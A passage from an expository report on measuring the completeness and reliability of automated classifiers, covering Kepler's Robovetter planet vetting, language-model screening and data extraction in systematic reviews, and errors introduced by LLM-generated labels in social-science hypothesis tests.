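*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) presents the final catalogue, which uses Data Release 25 (DR25), Kepler's last full processing of the data. An improved version of the vetting program, the Robovetter, classified all 32,534 usable signals that the search found. The Robovetter is a decision tree with thresholds that astronomers set, and it imitates the steps the human team used to follow. A signal must pass every test to become a planet candidate, and the program records which test each rejected signal failed.

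Most of the tests check whether the dips look like transits. The program overlays all of a star's dips to get an average curve, which it compares with the shape of known transits. It also checks whether a single dip supplies most of the signal, and whether the star brightens at other times as strongly as it dims. Newer tests assess each dip separately. The program discards a dip if too much data around it is missing, if its shape is closer to a known artefact than to a transit, or if its timing coincides with dips in many other signals. At least three dips must remain, and together they must still be strong enough to count as a detection.

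Other tests look for eclipsing stars. Two stars that pass in front of each other usually produce two different dips per orbit, so the program searches for a second dip and compares the depths of alternate dips. It also rejects deep, V-shaped dips. If the centre of the light shifts during a dip, the signal probably comes from a neighbouring star. The program also compares the timing of each signal with that of other signals and known variable stars, since light from one bright object can leak into the recordings of many others.

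The Robovetter passed 4,034 planet candidates, 219 of them new. It also rejected 44 of 2,279 planets that astronomers had already confirmed, and Thompson and colleagues say most of these rejections were plainly wrong. Kepler-62f, for example, has only four transits in the data. The program discarded one because it fell at the edge of a gap and another because it coincided with dips elsewhere, which left too few for the planet to pass.

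Thompson and colleagues left known planets marked as false positives when the program had rejected them. They tell anyone estimating how common planets are to use only the catalogue's own classifications. Astronomers would restore famous planets by hand, but not the artificial planets used to measure how many the program misses, so the measured miss rate would no longer apply to the catalogue.

### Artificial planets and guaranteed false alarms

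The team added an artificial transit signal to the raw pixel data of each of 146,294 stars, then ran the data through the same search and Robovetter as the real recordings. Completeness, the astronomers' word for sensitivity, is the share of these injected planets that come out as candidates. Both the search and the vetting lose some of them. The Robovetter passed 85.2% of the injected planets that the search found.

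That average depends on which planets the team chose to inject. They injected many small planets and planets with long orbits, which are the hardest to detect, so a user has to look up the completeness for the kind of planet in question. The average also applies to only one version of the software. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that completeness varied significantly between versions, so the tests need repeating after each change.

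To measure false alarms, the team needed data with Kepler's noise but not its planets, and they made it in two ways. For inversion, they turned each star's brightness record upside down. A real transit then becomes a brief brightening, which the search ignores, but the drifting electrical noise is fairly symmetrical, so it still produces dips. For scrambling, they changed the order of the four years of data, so that a planet's dips are no longer evenly spaced but random glitches can still line up by chance as often as before. The team also removed stars with known planets or eclipsing companions, so any candidate from the altered data should be a false alarm.

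The altered data produced 28,735 signals. The Robovetter rejected 99.6% of them and passed 119.

This rejection rate is not the share of candidates that are real, which astronomers call reliability and which corresponds to precision. Reliability also depends on how many false alarms there were to begin with:

reliability = 1 − (signals rejected ÷ candidates) × (1 − rejection rate) ÷ rejection rate

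Suppose the program rejects 5,000 signals, passes 100, and catches 98.8% of false alarms. There are then about 5,061 false alarms in total (5,000 ÷ 0.988), so about 61 of the 100 signals that passed are false alarms and only 39 are real planets. This calculation ignores the few real planets among the rejected signals, which make little difference when false alarms are so numerous.

Those numbers are close to what happened for weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, the region that includes planets like Earth.

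| Candidates | Completeness of the vetting | Reliability against false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits under 100 days, all stars | over 85% | over 98% |
| Orbits of 200 to 500 days, weak signals, all stars | about 74% | about 37% |
| Orbits of 200 to 500 days, weak signals, stars broadly like the Sun | about 77% | about 50% |

Reliability was 97% across the whole catalogue, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that about half of the most Earth-like group were noise. The Robovetter rejected nearly as high a share of false alarms in that group (98.8%) as it did overall (99.6%). Reliability was lower there because planets were scarce and false alarms were plentiful, as with the rare records in the earlier screening example.

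### From candidates to planets

With both rates known, the correction is short:

true count ≈ observed count × reliability ÷ completeness

If a catalogue lists 50 candidates and has a reliability of 60%, 30 of them are real planets. If the vetting has a completeness of 75%, those 30 are three quarters of the planets it should have passed, so the true count is 40.

The table gives a completeness of 85% and a reliability of 98% for short orbits, so the true number of planets there is about 15% higher than the number of candidates. For weak signals from long orbits around Sun-like stars, the true number is about a third lower. Comparing the two without correcting the counts would therefore make distant planets look too common relative to close ones, which is an example of differential error.

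A full estimate must also account for planets the search missed and for the many whose orbits never cross our line of sight. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates*, put the combined correction factor at more than 10,000 for planets within 20% of Earth's size and orbital period. Their sample had only one candidate in that range, and its reliability was low. With a correction this large, a single false alarm can greatly change the estimate.

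Bryson and colleagues handled this by repeating their calculation 100 times and including each candidate with a probability equal to its reliability, so a candidate with a reliability of 0.9 appeared in about 90 runs. They estimated that every hundred stars somewhat like the Sun have 1.5 planets close to Earth in size and orbital period, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.6. When they corrected for completeness but ignored reliability, the estimate was 3.4, with a range of 2.2 to 5.2, which barely overlaps the first. For a much wider group of planets, with orbital periods of 50 to 400 days and radii 0.75 to 2.5 times Earth's, ignoring reliability raised the estimate from 43 to 61 planets per hundred stars.

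Besides labelling, measurements of the stars were another large source of error. Using older measurements instead of the newer ones raised the reliability-corrected estimate for Earth-like planets by about 80%, mainly because a planet's size is calculated from its star's size.

A good correction should give similar answers whether the vetting is strict or lenient. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues tested this in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) by running the Robovetter with four sets of thresholds and measuring the completeness and reliability of each resulting catalogue. The table gives their estimates of planets per star for the wider group.

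| Catalogue | Completeness correction only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter thresholds | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Original DR25 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| More lenient thresholds | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Thresholds tuned to restore possible planets | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Without the reliability correction, the highest estimate is 78% above the lowest, but the correction reduces the gap to 17%, well within the uncertainty. For some narrower groups, the uncorrected estimates differed by more than a factor of three. The lenient catalogue added 14 candidates to the original, but only five looked like plausible planets when the team inspected them by eye. The lenient catalogue's corrected estimate still hardly differed from the original's.

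Some astronomers had tried the simpler remedy of keeping only the candidates that the Robovetter passed with high confidence. The program calculates its confidence score by varying its measurements within their uncertainties thousands of times and recording how often the signal still passes. The score is not the probability that the planet is real, and some of the guaranteed false alarms scored as high as 0.92. Bryson and colleagues found that dropping all candidates below 0.9 brought the four estimates closer together, but not as close as the full correction did, and discarded data. They recommend a score cutoff only where nobody can measure reliability.

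### Whether simulated errors match real ones

All of this relies on the altered data producing the same mix of false alarms as the real data. Inversion does not reproduce the sudden drops in sensitivity that follow a cosmic-ray hit, because those drops look different upside down. Scrambling produces too little of the noise that repeats every 372 days. Thompson and colleagues compared how often each test rejected real and simulated signals, and in some ranges of orbital period the shares differed by as much as 40%. They said they were "cautiously satisfied" with the match. *A Unified Treatment of Kepler Occurrence to Trace Planet Evolution I* (2023), which uses the same method, states more firmly that the simulated false alarms have the same statistics as the main source of real ones.

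The estimated reliability of weak signals in long orbits depends heavily on the choice of simulation. Thompson and colleagues got 24% using only inverted data and 51% using only scrambled data, so fifty candidates would contain either 12 planets or about 25. They expect the true figure to lie in between, and the 37% in the catalogue comes from combining the two sets.

This sensitivity arises because the rejection rate is so close to 100%. The inverted data gave a rejection rate of 98.5% and the scrambled data 99.1%, so the share that gets through falls from 1.5% to 0.9%, and the formula multiplies that share by a very large number of rejected signals. A rejection rate measured slightly too low can even produce a negative reliability, like the negative number of patients in the second sildenafil example. Bryson and colleagues encountered this with their lenient catalogue and had to add a lower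 limit of zero to the calculation.

The agreement between the four catalogues is good evidence that the simulations are roughly right, but all four corrections use the same simulated data, so they could share a flaw. Thompson and colleagues also used simulated signals both to help choose the thresholds and to measure the result, which tends to make a program look better than it is. The first Bryson study used two further scrambled datasets that arrived too late for the catalogue, so its measurements were somewhat more independent.

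The uncertainty is a bigger problem for claims about a single planet. Astronomers announced Kepler-452b in 2015 as a planet somewhat larger than Earth in a 385-day orbit, and the Robovetter passed it. *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection* (2018) examines this case and notes that a rejection rate of 98.3% still lets through 17 of every thousand false alarms. It describes the mismatch between simulated and real false alarms as a larger source of error than the simplifications in its own calculation. It argues that such planets should not be called confirmed until another instrument has detected them.

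Reliability against false alarms also leaves out eclipsing stars mistaken for planets. Astronomers assess those with a separate probability calculation, which works poorly on weak signals. Completeness covers only the kinds of planet whose signals the team injected. Planets that orbit two stars, for example, have irregular transits that the search could not find, so the catalogue contains none of the confirmed ones and can't be used to count them.

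Most fields could not run even imperfect versions of these tests. Astronomers know the shape of a transit well enough to simulate a realistic one, and a planet can only dim its star, so turning the data upside down leaves no real transits to find. Proteins and abstracts have no obvious equivalent. A researcher could hide fake abstracts among search results, but they might be easier to recognise than the real ones that the software misses. Researchers also have no way to turn a real archive into one that certainly contains nothing relevant but is just as easy to misclassify. They have to establish the true answers one at a time, by experiment or by reading, which is why validation samples can be as small as the 32 uninfected people used to estimate the HIV test's specificity.

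### Machine learning and TESS

NASA's TESS telescope has been searching most of the sky for planets since 2018, and astronomers now vet many of its signals with neural networks trained on labelled examples. *ExoMiner++* (2025) describes a network trained first on Kepler's labels, because the TESS labels are noisier and more ambiguous. It classified 7,330 of 147,568 unlabelled signals as planet candidates. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (2026) extends the method to the telescope's full-frame images.

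A trained network with fixed settings is as repeatable as a set of rules, so astronomers can test it with artificial planets in the same way. Comparing its output with existing labels is a weaker test, as it was for the enzyme predictions. The first ExoMiner++ model gave the same label to 1,797 of the 2,506 objects that astronomers had listed as planet candidates, but the other 709 could be false positives or planets that the model missed.

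*LEO-Vetter* (2025), an automated vetting program for TESS, follows Kepler's approach more closely. Its developers tested it on about 62,000 signals from injected planets and 16,000 from scrambled data, and searched for the thresholds that brought completeness and reliability both as close to 100% as possible. They first had to clean the test data, because some of the signals came from real planets or eclipsing stars. A few of these were planet candidates that nobody had identified before.

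*NEMESIS* (2026), a survey of small, cool stars near the Sun, reports 262 candidates and uses injected planets to correct its estimate of how common planets are. It counts an injected planet as missed even if the search never registered a signal, so its completeness estimate accounts for losses before vetting. But its team added the artificial transits to brightness measurements already extracted from the images, whereas Kepler's team added them to the pixels. The *NEMESIS* test therefore doesn't measure losses during extraction.

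The main obstacle to wider use of injection tests is computing time. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (2026) reports 10,000 new TESS candidates from a search that took about six months. A full injection test would mean repeating the search several times for every star, so the team did not attempt it. They think modern graphics processors, up to about 50 times faster than the hardware they used, may make it feasible. Until somebody runs the test, astronomers can pick plenty of targets for other telescopes from the list, but they can't use it to work out how common such planets are.

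## Systematic reviews: when a language model decides which studies to read

Most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to vaccination schedules, are based on systematic reviews. Like Kepler's planet search, a review starts with many candidates, nearly all irrelevant, and somebody has to decide which to keep. There is no good equivalent of Kepler's artificial planets, so researchers usually judge screening software against people's earlier decisions, and people miss studies too.

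### From search to pooled result

A review team first writes a protocol, which fixes the question and the rules for including a study. It then searches several databases with broad terms, because nobody will look at a study that the search doesn't return. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues repeated the searches for all 23 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database (*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, 2025). They got between 189 and 20,319 records per review, and the median review had included nine.

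The team then screens the records in two passes. Reviewers first read only the titles and abstracts and discard records that are clearly irrelevant. They then read the full text of the rest. They can wrongly exclude relevant studies in either pass.

Next, reviewers extract data from each included study, such as the number of patients in each group and how many recovered, and judge how well it was run. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Each study's weight is usually one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in its result.

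One wrong number at this point can badly distort the pooled result. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group and reports each group's mean blood pressure with a standard error of 2. The standard deviation, the spread between individual patients, is then 20. If somebody copies the 2 into the column for standard deviations, the trial looks ten times as precise as it is. Its weight rises a hundredfold, and the pooled result depends almost entirely on that trial.

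### How much people miss

In a randomised trial of crowd-based abstract screening, a single screener missed about 13% of the relevant studies, and two screeners working independently missed about 3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the pairs would have missed just under 2%, so their errors overlapped only a little.

Other comparisons give quite different figures. In one synthesis, the median loss for single screeners was 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%. Sanghera and colleagues asked three researchers to screen 800 abstracts, and each missed between 22% and 28% of the studies that the Cochrane teams had included. The researchers were working on 23 topics that other people had chosen, which may be harder than screening for their own reviews.

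People also make mistakes when they extract data. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors. Most of these errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some matter more.

Whether software does better than people therefore depends a good deal on which people.

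### otto-SR

otto-SR, an LLM system built by a team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto, has produced one of the most impressive results so far. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data, and its developers had not released it to the public as of 2026.

The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test of otto-SR on 32,357 records from five completed reviews. otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included after reading the full texts, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. Both were about equally good at rejecting irrelevant records, with specificities of about 98%. In a separate test on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly and the researchers 79.7%. The answer key for that test came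 from blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data, which allowed for errors in the original extraction.

The gap between otto-SR and the human reviewers is large in extraction and larger in screening. Cao, presenting the work at a conference in May 2026, described the comparison as one with "traditional dual human workflows", but a human sensitivity of 81.7% is low for a pair of screeners. The pairs in the randomised trial found about 97% of relevant studies. Reviews differ in difficulty, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the safer reading is that otto-SR screened about as well as a good pair of people and much better than the particular people in its comparison.

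The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. The 0.25 must be an interpolation between two reviews, and by the usual method of calculating quartiles it means that otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies from nine reviews and at least one from each of the other three. It also found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may have been published after the original searches, because the task included updating the reviews.

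When the team pooled the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it. If the additional studies belonged in the reviews, the new results are better than the old ones, so a change in significance isn't necessarily an error by otto-SR. The changes also don't show how far the estimates moved, because a result close to the conventional threshold can cross it after a tiny change.

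They also don't show what results otto-SR would have produced on its own. According to the revised abstract of the preprint, two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, and the new meta-analyses used the output only after this check. Cao's conference abstract doesn't mention the check. It reports that the system redid the reviews in two days, work that would take people about 12 years, and concludes that LLMs can do this "with superhuman performance". Someone who read only the conference abstract would reasonably think that no person had checked the results.

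The check was also easier than in ordinary use. Each of the 12 reviews already existed, so the team could look for discrepancies against the list of included studies that Cochrane's authors had compiled by hand. A team starting a new review has no such list. It could have people check the studies that the software kept, but the false exclusions would be among the tens of thousands that the software discarded.

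### Screening realistic search results

Sanghera and colleagues used two datasets. The smaller one contained the 800 abstracts that the three researchers screened, of which 271, about a third, were relevant. The larger one contained all 119,695 records with abstracts from the 23 searches, and the same 271 studies made up about one in 440 of them.

On the small set, the best model reached a precision of 93%. On the large one, precision ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% because relevant records were much rarer, as in the earlier example with ten thousand records, not because the models were worse at reading abstracts. GPT-3.5, instructed to lean heavily towards inclusion, kept every relevant abstract in the small set but also 61% of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, people would have to read about 73,000 of the large set's 119,695 records to find the 271 relevant ones.

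This is tedious and expensive, but it loses no studies. The sensitivity on the large set is more worrying. It ranged from 75.6% to 100%, depending on the model and its instructions, so the worst combination missed about a quarter of the relevant studies. The team got better results by combining decisions, for example by keeping a record if either a person or a model selected it. Dozens of these combined methods missed none of the 271 studies, but the team tried a very large number of them, and some would have done well partly by luck.

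Sanghera and colleagues treated the original Cochrane decisions as correct, as is usual in such tests. A relevant study that a model found but Cochrane's reviewers had overlooked therefore counted as a false positive, and one that both overlooked didn't count as an error.

The choice of score also affects which model ranks best. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test of several models on 9,695 software engineering articles. The most accurate model had lost 63.3% of the relevant ones. When the models were ranked by a measure that penalised losing a relevant article ten times as heavily as keeping an irrelevant one, the top model had lost only 5.8%. The paper also examined 29 papers on LLM screening and found that five claimed savings in work, but none of those five quantified the harm from losing relevant studies.

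More recent tests still find large differences between models. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) tested three models on five reviews from their own department in Bangkok. Aiming to lose no relevant studies, they refined the instructions and told the models to keep any abstract that did not clearly contradict the criteria. The ranges in the table run from the worst review to the best.

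| Model | Sensitivity on abstracts | Sensitivity on full texts | Reduction in abstracts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 90–100% | 93–100% | 62–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% | 83–100% | 65–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% | 67–90% | 76–99% |

Qwen saved the most work and lost the most studies. The full-text figures leave out losses at the abstract stage, because Looareesuwan and colleagues put the studies that a model had missed as abstracts back in before testing it on full texts, so that they could measure each stage separately. In a continuous pipeline the losses would compound, so a model that keeps 90% of relevant studies at each stage would end up with 81%. The team intends the models to support a second human reviewer and did not test them as a pipeline that runs by itself.

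For their review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) used two Llama models to screen 1,888 records. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or where either model's self-reported confidence was below 80%. This process excluded 1,498 records. When the team compared the models with human decisions on 150 records, one model had found 67.5% of the relevant records and the other 80%.

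Wang and colleagues argue that using two models and human adjudication makes up for the errors of each, but this helps only when at least one model keeps the study or marks it as uncertain. Of the 80 relevant records in the sample, one model missed 26 and the other 16. The two would have about 5 misses in common if their errors were independent, and 16, a fifth of the relevant records, if the first model missed everything the second did. Two models from the same family, given the same instructions, probably share many errors, and people would not normally check a study that both confidently excluded.

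The team describes the sample as a random draw from the 1,888 records, and 53% of it was relevant. That would imply about 1,000 relevant records in the whole collection, but only 390 went on to full-text review. Either the sample wasn't representative or the screening missed far more relevant records than the measured sensitivities would account for.

Problems like this are common in the field. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined 229 studies that had tested LLMs on 440 review tasks. They single out one safeguard, locking the test set, which means putting the test records out of reach before anyone adjusts the instructions. Without it, a team can keep rewording its instructions until the model does well on those particular records, and the final score then partly reflects the rewording. Researchers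 in the reviewed studies reported locking the test set for only one of the 440 tasks.

Some of them may have done it without saying so, but a reader can't tell which, and the studies also scored poorly on describing their protocols and the models they used. Locking also can't prevent leakage through training data. Most tests use published reviews, and a model's training data may contain a review's list of included studies, which would make an old review easier to reproduce than a new one. Meanwhile, the researchers claimed that LLMs beat a comparator in 65% of the tasks and were ready for practical use in 47%, though they nearly always qualified the claim of readiness.

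Nearly all the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may well lose fewer studies, which is a reason to repeat the tests with proper safeguards. But a review team still can't predict how many studies it will lose on its own topic, because losses varied from review to review even with the same model.

### What lost studies do to the answer

Losing a study matters to a patient only if it changes what the review concludes. For a pooled average, the size of the change depends on how much weight the lost studies would have carried and how different their results were:

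error in the pooled result = share of weight lost × (average of kept studies − average of lost studies)

A review might cover ten equally large trials of a blood pressure drug. In seven trials on middle-aged patients, the drug lowers pressure by 10 points. In three trials on older patients, it lowers pressure by 4. The average over all ten is 8.2. If a screening program loses three trials at random, the average typically moves up or down by about 0.6, and over many such reviews these errors cancel out. If the program loses the three trials on older patients, the average becomes 10, an error of 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. Random loss would remove those three trials once in 120 times, but a program that systematically misreads "geriatric" would remove them every time. The review would also have no evidence about older patients.

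The best-known evidence that lost studies often don't matter predates LLMs. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues studied ranked screening in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019). In ranked screening, software sorts the records by likely relevance but discards none. People read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as it learns from their decisions, so most relevant studies turn up early. Reviewers save work by stopping before the end, which in effect excludes whatever they haven't read.

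So the reviewers need a rule for when to stop. They could stop once the software's relevance scores fall below some threshold, but they might still miss relevant studies. Researchers who build such systems have usually aimed to find 95% of the relevant studies. Norman and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether finding 95% was necessary or enough to leave the review's results unchanged. Missing a single study could in principle change a conclusion, but a review could also miss many studies and still get the same average.

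They proposed stopping the screening instead when the meta-analysis's estimate appears to be accurate within a limit set in advance. The software recalculates the estimate as reviewers find studies. In the team's simulation on 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, reviewers could have stopped after reading an average of 30% of the records, having found about 70% of the relevant studies. The resulting estimates of the tests' accuracy would have been off by 1.3% on average. For comparison, the team expected an average discrepancy of 2% just from repeating the original reviews' calculations.

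This result is striking because a system that found 70% of the studies would fail nearly every standard in the field. But a stable estimate shows only that the studies found so far agree with one another. If the unread studies are different, the estimate will settle on the wrong value and the rule will not detect the error. The simulation suggests that this was uncommon in reviews of diagnostic tests, where the ranking depends on how an abstract describes a test and is unlikely to depend on how well the test performed. The simulation also covered only the pooled averages and their confidence intervals, whereas a review usually has other purposes, such as finding out whether a test works less well in children.

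In *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews* (2025), Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues at the York Health Economics Consortium gave an AI screening tool called EasySLR the full texts from three finished reviews, two on adult-onset Still's disease, a rare inflammatory illness, and one on multiple sclerosis. The tool wrongly excluded 29 records. In the review of the economic burden of Still's disease, 45% of its exclusions were wrong, compared with 1% in the multiple sclerosis review.

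Of the 29 records, 17 were the main publication of a study. Bishop and colleagues judged that losing 12 of these 17 could have affected the review's results. Some covered a region or patient group that no other included study covered. Others reported an outcome that was otherwise missing, or contradicted the rest of the evidence. People who knew the reviews well made these judgements, and the team did not recalculate any pooled estimate. "Could have affected" is also a fairly easy standard to meet, since in a small literature almost every study is unique in some respect.

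The two findings are compatible. Norman and colleagues measured the average in meta-analyses with at least three studies. Their rule let reviewers stop reading only once that average looked reliable, so they had to continue when studies were scarce. EasySLR had no such rule and excluded papers one at a time, without considering the rest of the review. Bishop and colleagues also counted any effect on the results, including the loss of a subgroup that would hardly have changed an average. A tool could therefore do little harm by losing 30% of a large, uniform literature, but real damage by losing two papers on a rare disease.

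Many reviews are small. Nine of the 23 in Sanghera's set included five studies or fewer. For a review with nine relevant studies, even otto-SR's sensitivity of 96.7% would leave about a one in four chance of missing at least one, assuming its errors are independent.

Rapid reviews, which save time by searching less thoroughly, show the same dependence on size. Norman and colleagues cite a study in which limiting the search changed the conclusions of 36% of reviews, but only 11% of those with at least ten studies. The most common change was that the reviewers became less confident. In another study, searching only PubMed, the main free medical database, changed the estimate by 5% or more in 19% of meta-analyses. These changes favoured the treatment as often as the comparison group, as expected if studies are lost roughly at random. Dropping small trials or restricting the review by publication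 date was riskier.

Whether LLM screening loses studies at random therefore matters at least as much as how many it loses. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines the disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews. In 49 cases a model had excluded a paper that people had included. Four of those were human mistakes, but the others mostly followed patterns. Models misidentified the topic, interpreted a term too narrowly or rejected papers whose abstracts didn't state the key concept outright. For example, one model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as unrelated to the software industry.

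Errors with causes like these will recur whenever the same wording does. They won't necessarily bias a result, because authors' choice of words may be unrelated to their findings, but sometimes the two are related. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, the models rejected several papers on subjects such as disengagement because the abstracts didn't use the words "participation" or "contribution". Without those papers, the review could mainly describe the women who stayed.

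Human screeners also miss unusual studies. In one review of fibromyalgia treatments, English-speaking reviewers wrongly excluded 6 of 53 non-English papers. This kind of selective loss may be fairly harmless, since studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that leaving out non-English papers rarely changed a meta-analysis. But the human screeners on a team have different blind spots, whereas a popular model could repeat the same errors across hundreds of reviews.

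### RAISE and the CESAR trial

In a joint position statement, Cochrane and its three partner organisations let reviewers use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review (Flemyng et al., 2025). Reviewers remain responsible for the result. Cochrane has since added a heading to its reviews under which authors disclose their use of AI.

The statement supports the Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations, which address tool developers as well as reviewers. Cochrane says developers should publish information about how their system works, its terms of use, its evaluations, and its strengths and limitations. The fourth version of RAISE, from March 2026, has clearer guidance on "responsible handover", a framework for judging whether a tool is suitable before a review team adopts it.

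This is a sensible division of labour, since few review teams could evaluate a commercial tool themselves. But it depends on developers having good evaluations to publish, and Lai and colleagues' findings suggest that these are rare. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool. The biggest obstacle was not knowing enough about how well the tools worked.

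Cochrane is trying to fill this gap with a trial called CESAR. Its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (2026), uses the design of the platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once against a shared control group. CESAR tests AI tools in the same way, with the ordinary human process as the control. After an interim analysis, the organisers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the trial.

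The trial takes place inside 10 to 15 updates of real Cochrane reviews, with tools allocated at random. It compares human work with both partly and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, according to *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by Gartlehner, the trial's lead investigator. The team runs each fully automated task ten times in a day to see whether the answers change. It also classifies errors by their consequences. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it.

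There was no agreed standard for how good a tool has to be, so the organisers drew on a survey of what people in the field expect. They will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. They will drop an extraction tool if major errors make up more than 3% of its output. A screening tool can therefore stay in with a measured sensitivity below 95%. For example, one that found 36 of 40 relevant studies would have a sensitivity of 90%, but its interval would reach about 96%. These limits identify tools that are clearly not good enough, and passing them isn't evidence that a tool can safely work alone.

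Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. On alignment with RAISE, one of several selection criteria, the slides give Nested Knowledge 8 out of 10, the highest score of the nine shortlisted tools, and Laser AI 6, below otto-SR's 7. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the institutions he is affiliated with, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he has no personal interest in it. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article* reports that a Cochrane journal invited the company's founder and colleagues to describe their system, published the article in October 2025 and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest. The team had declared its affiliations and shares when it submitted the paper. These facts make random allocation and stopping rules set in advance more valuable,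 though they don't show that the tool is bad.

The most useful part of CESAR for this report is its plan to trace errors into the meta-analyses and into the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is. Norman and colleagues had already simulated such effects on finished reviews in 2019, so Gartlehner slightly overstates the case when, in Cochrane's account of the trial, he calls it the first study that aims to quantify them. However, CESAR follows current tools through live reviews.

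The project was due to run until 30 November 2026, according to the University for Continuing Education Krems. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later in the year. The findings will probably be more informative about sensitivity and time saved than about changed conclusions, because 15 reviews is a small number for detecting an uncommon event. If a tool's errors reversed the conclusion of one review in twenty, nearly half of 15-review trials would include no reversals.

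## Social science: language-model labels in statistical tests

Social scientists often turn texts into numbers. To find out whether a party has moved to the right, for example, they might pay people to label each sentence in its manifestos as economically left-wing, right-wing or neither. They then use the labels in a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one variable changes with another. An LLM can now do the labelling. A researcher describes the categories in a prompt (the written instructions to the model), runs the model on thousands of texts and analyses the labels as if people had assigned them.

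An LLM's labels depend on choices that look unimportant, such as the wording of the prompt. The model calculates a probability for each word that could come next, and its label is normally the most likely one. If a sentence gets 51% for "left" and 49% for "right", a slight rewording of the prompt can change the label to "right". On typical tasks from business strategy research, Camuffo and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt or a switch of model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

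### 2,361 hypotheses, tested twice

In 2025, researchers published a large test of how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions, a problem they called LLM hacking. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, on subjects such as stance, ideology, topic and hate speech, with texts ranging from tweets to party manifestos. Eighteen LLMs labelled about 145,000 items with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

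The team then split each dataset into two groups in many ways, either by a recorded fact, such as the author's sex, or by whether the text contained a certain word. This gave 2,361 hypotheses that a label was more common in one group than in the other. The team tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. They called a difference statistically significant if one that large would appear less than 5% of the time between groups that didn't really differ.

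The team treated the human labels as the truth. Suppose they mark 30% of one party's sentences as right-wing and 20% of another's, a significant difference. If the LLM's figures are 26% and 24%, and that gap is not significant, the LLM has missed an effect. If its figures are 20% and 30%, it has reversed the direction of the difference. If they are 40% and 20%, the team counted the conclusion as correct and recorded the exaggerated size separately. A false positive is a significant difference in the LLM's labels where the human labels show none.

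In the table, the false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The next two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed signs | Overall risk |
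|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels chosen at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

With GPT-4o, the conclusion was wrong for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference and 36% of those with one. The overall risk, 31%, is the average of these two rates. For a researcher who publishes only significant results, the share of those results that are false or point the wrong way is more relevant. These rates imply that this share is about a third if half of the hypotheses the researcher tests are true.

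The random labels missed almost every real effect but rarely produced a false positive, because random mistakes fall equally on both groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate, yet they produced false positives three times as often. Its errors must often have been differential, meaning more common in one group than in the other.

Even when the LLM labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, its size was off by 41 to 77% on average, depending on the model. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings came within 10% of the effect size from the human labels.

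### What raised the risk

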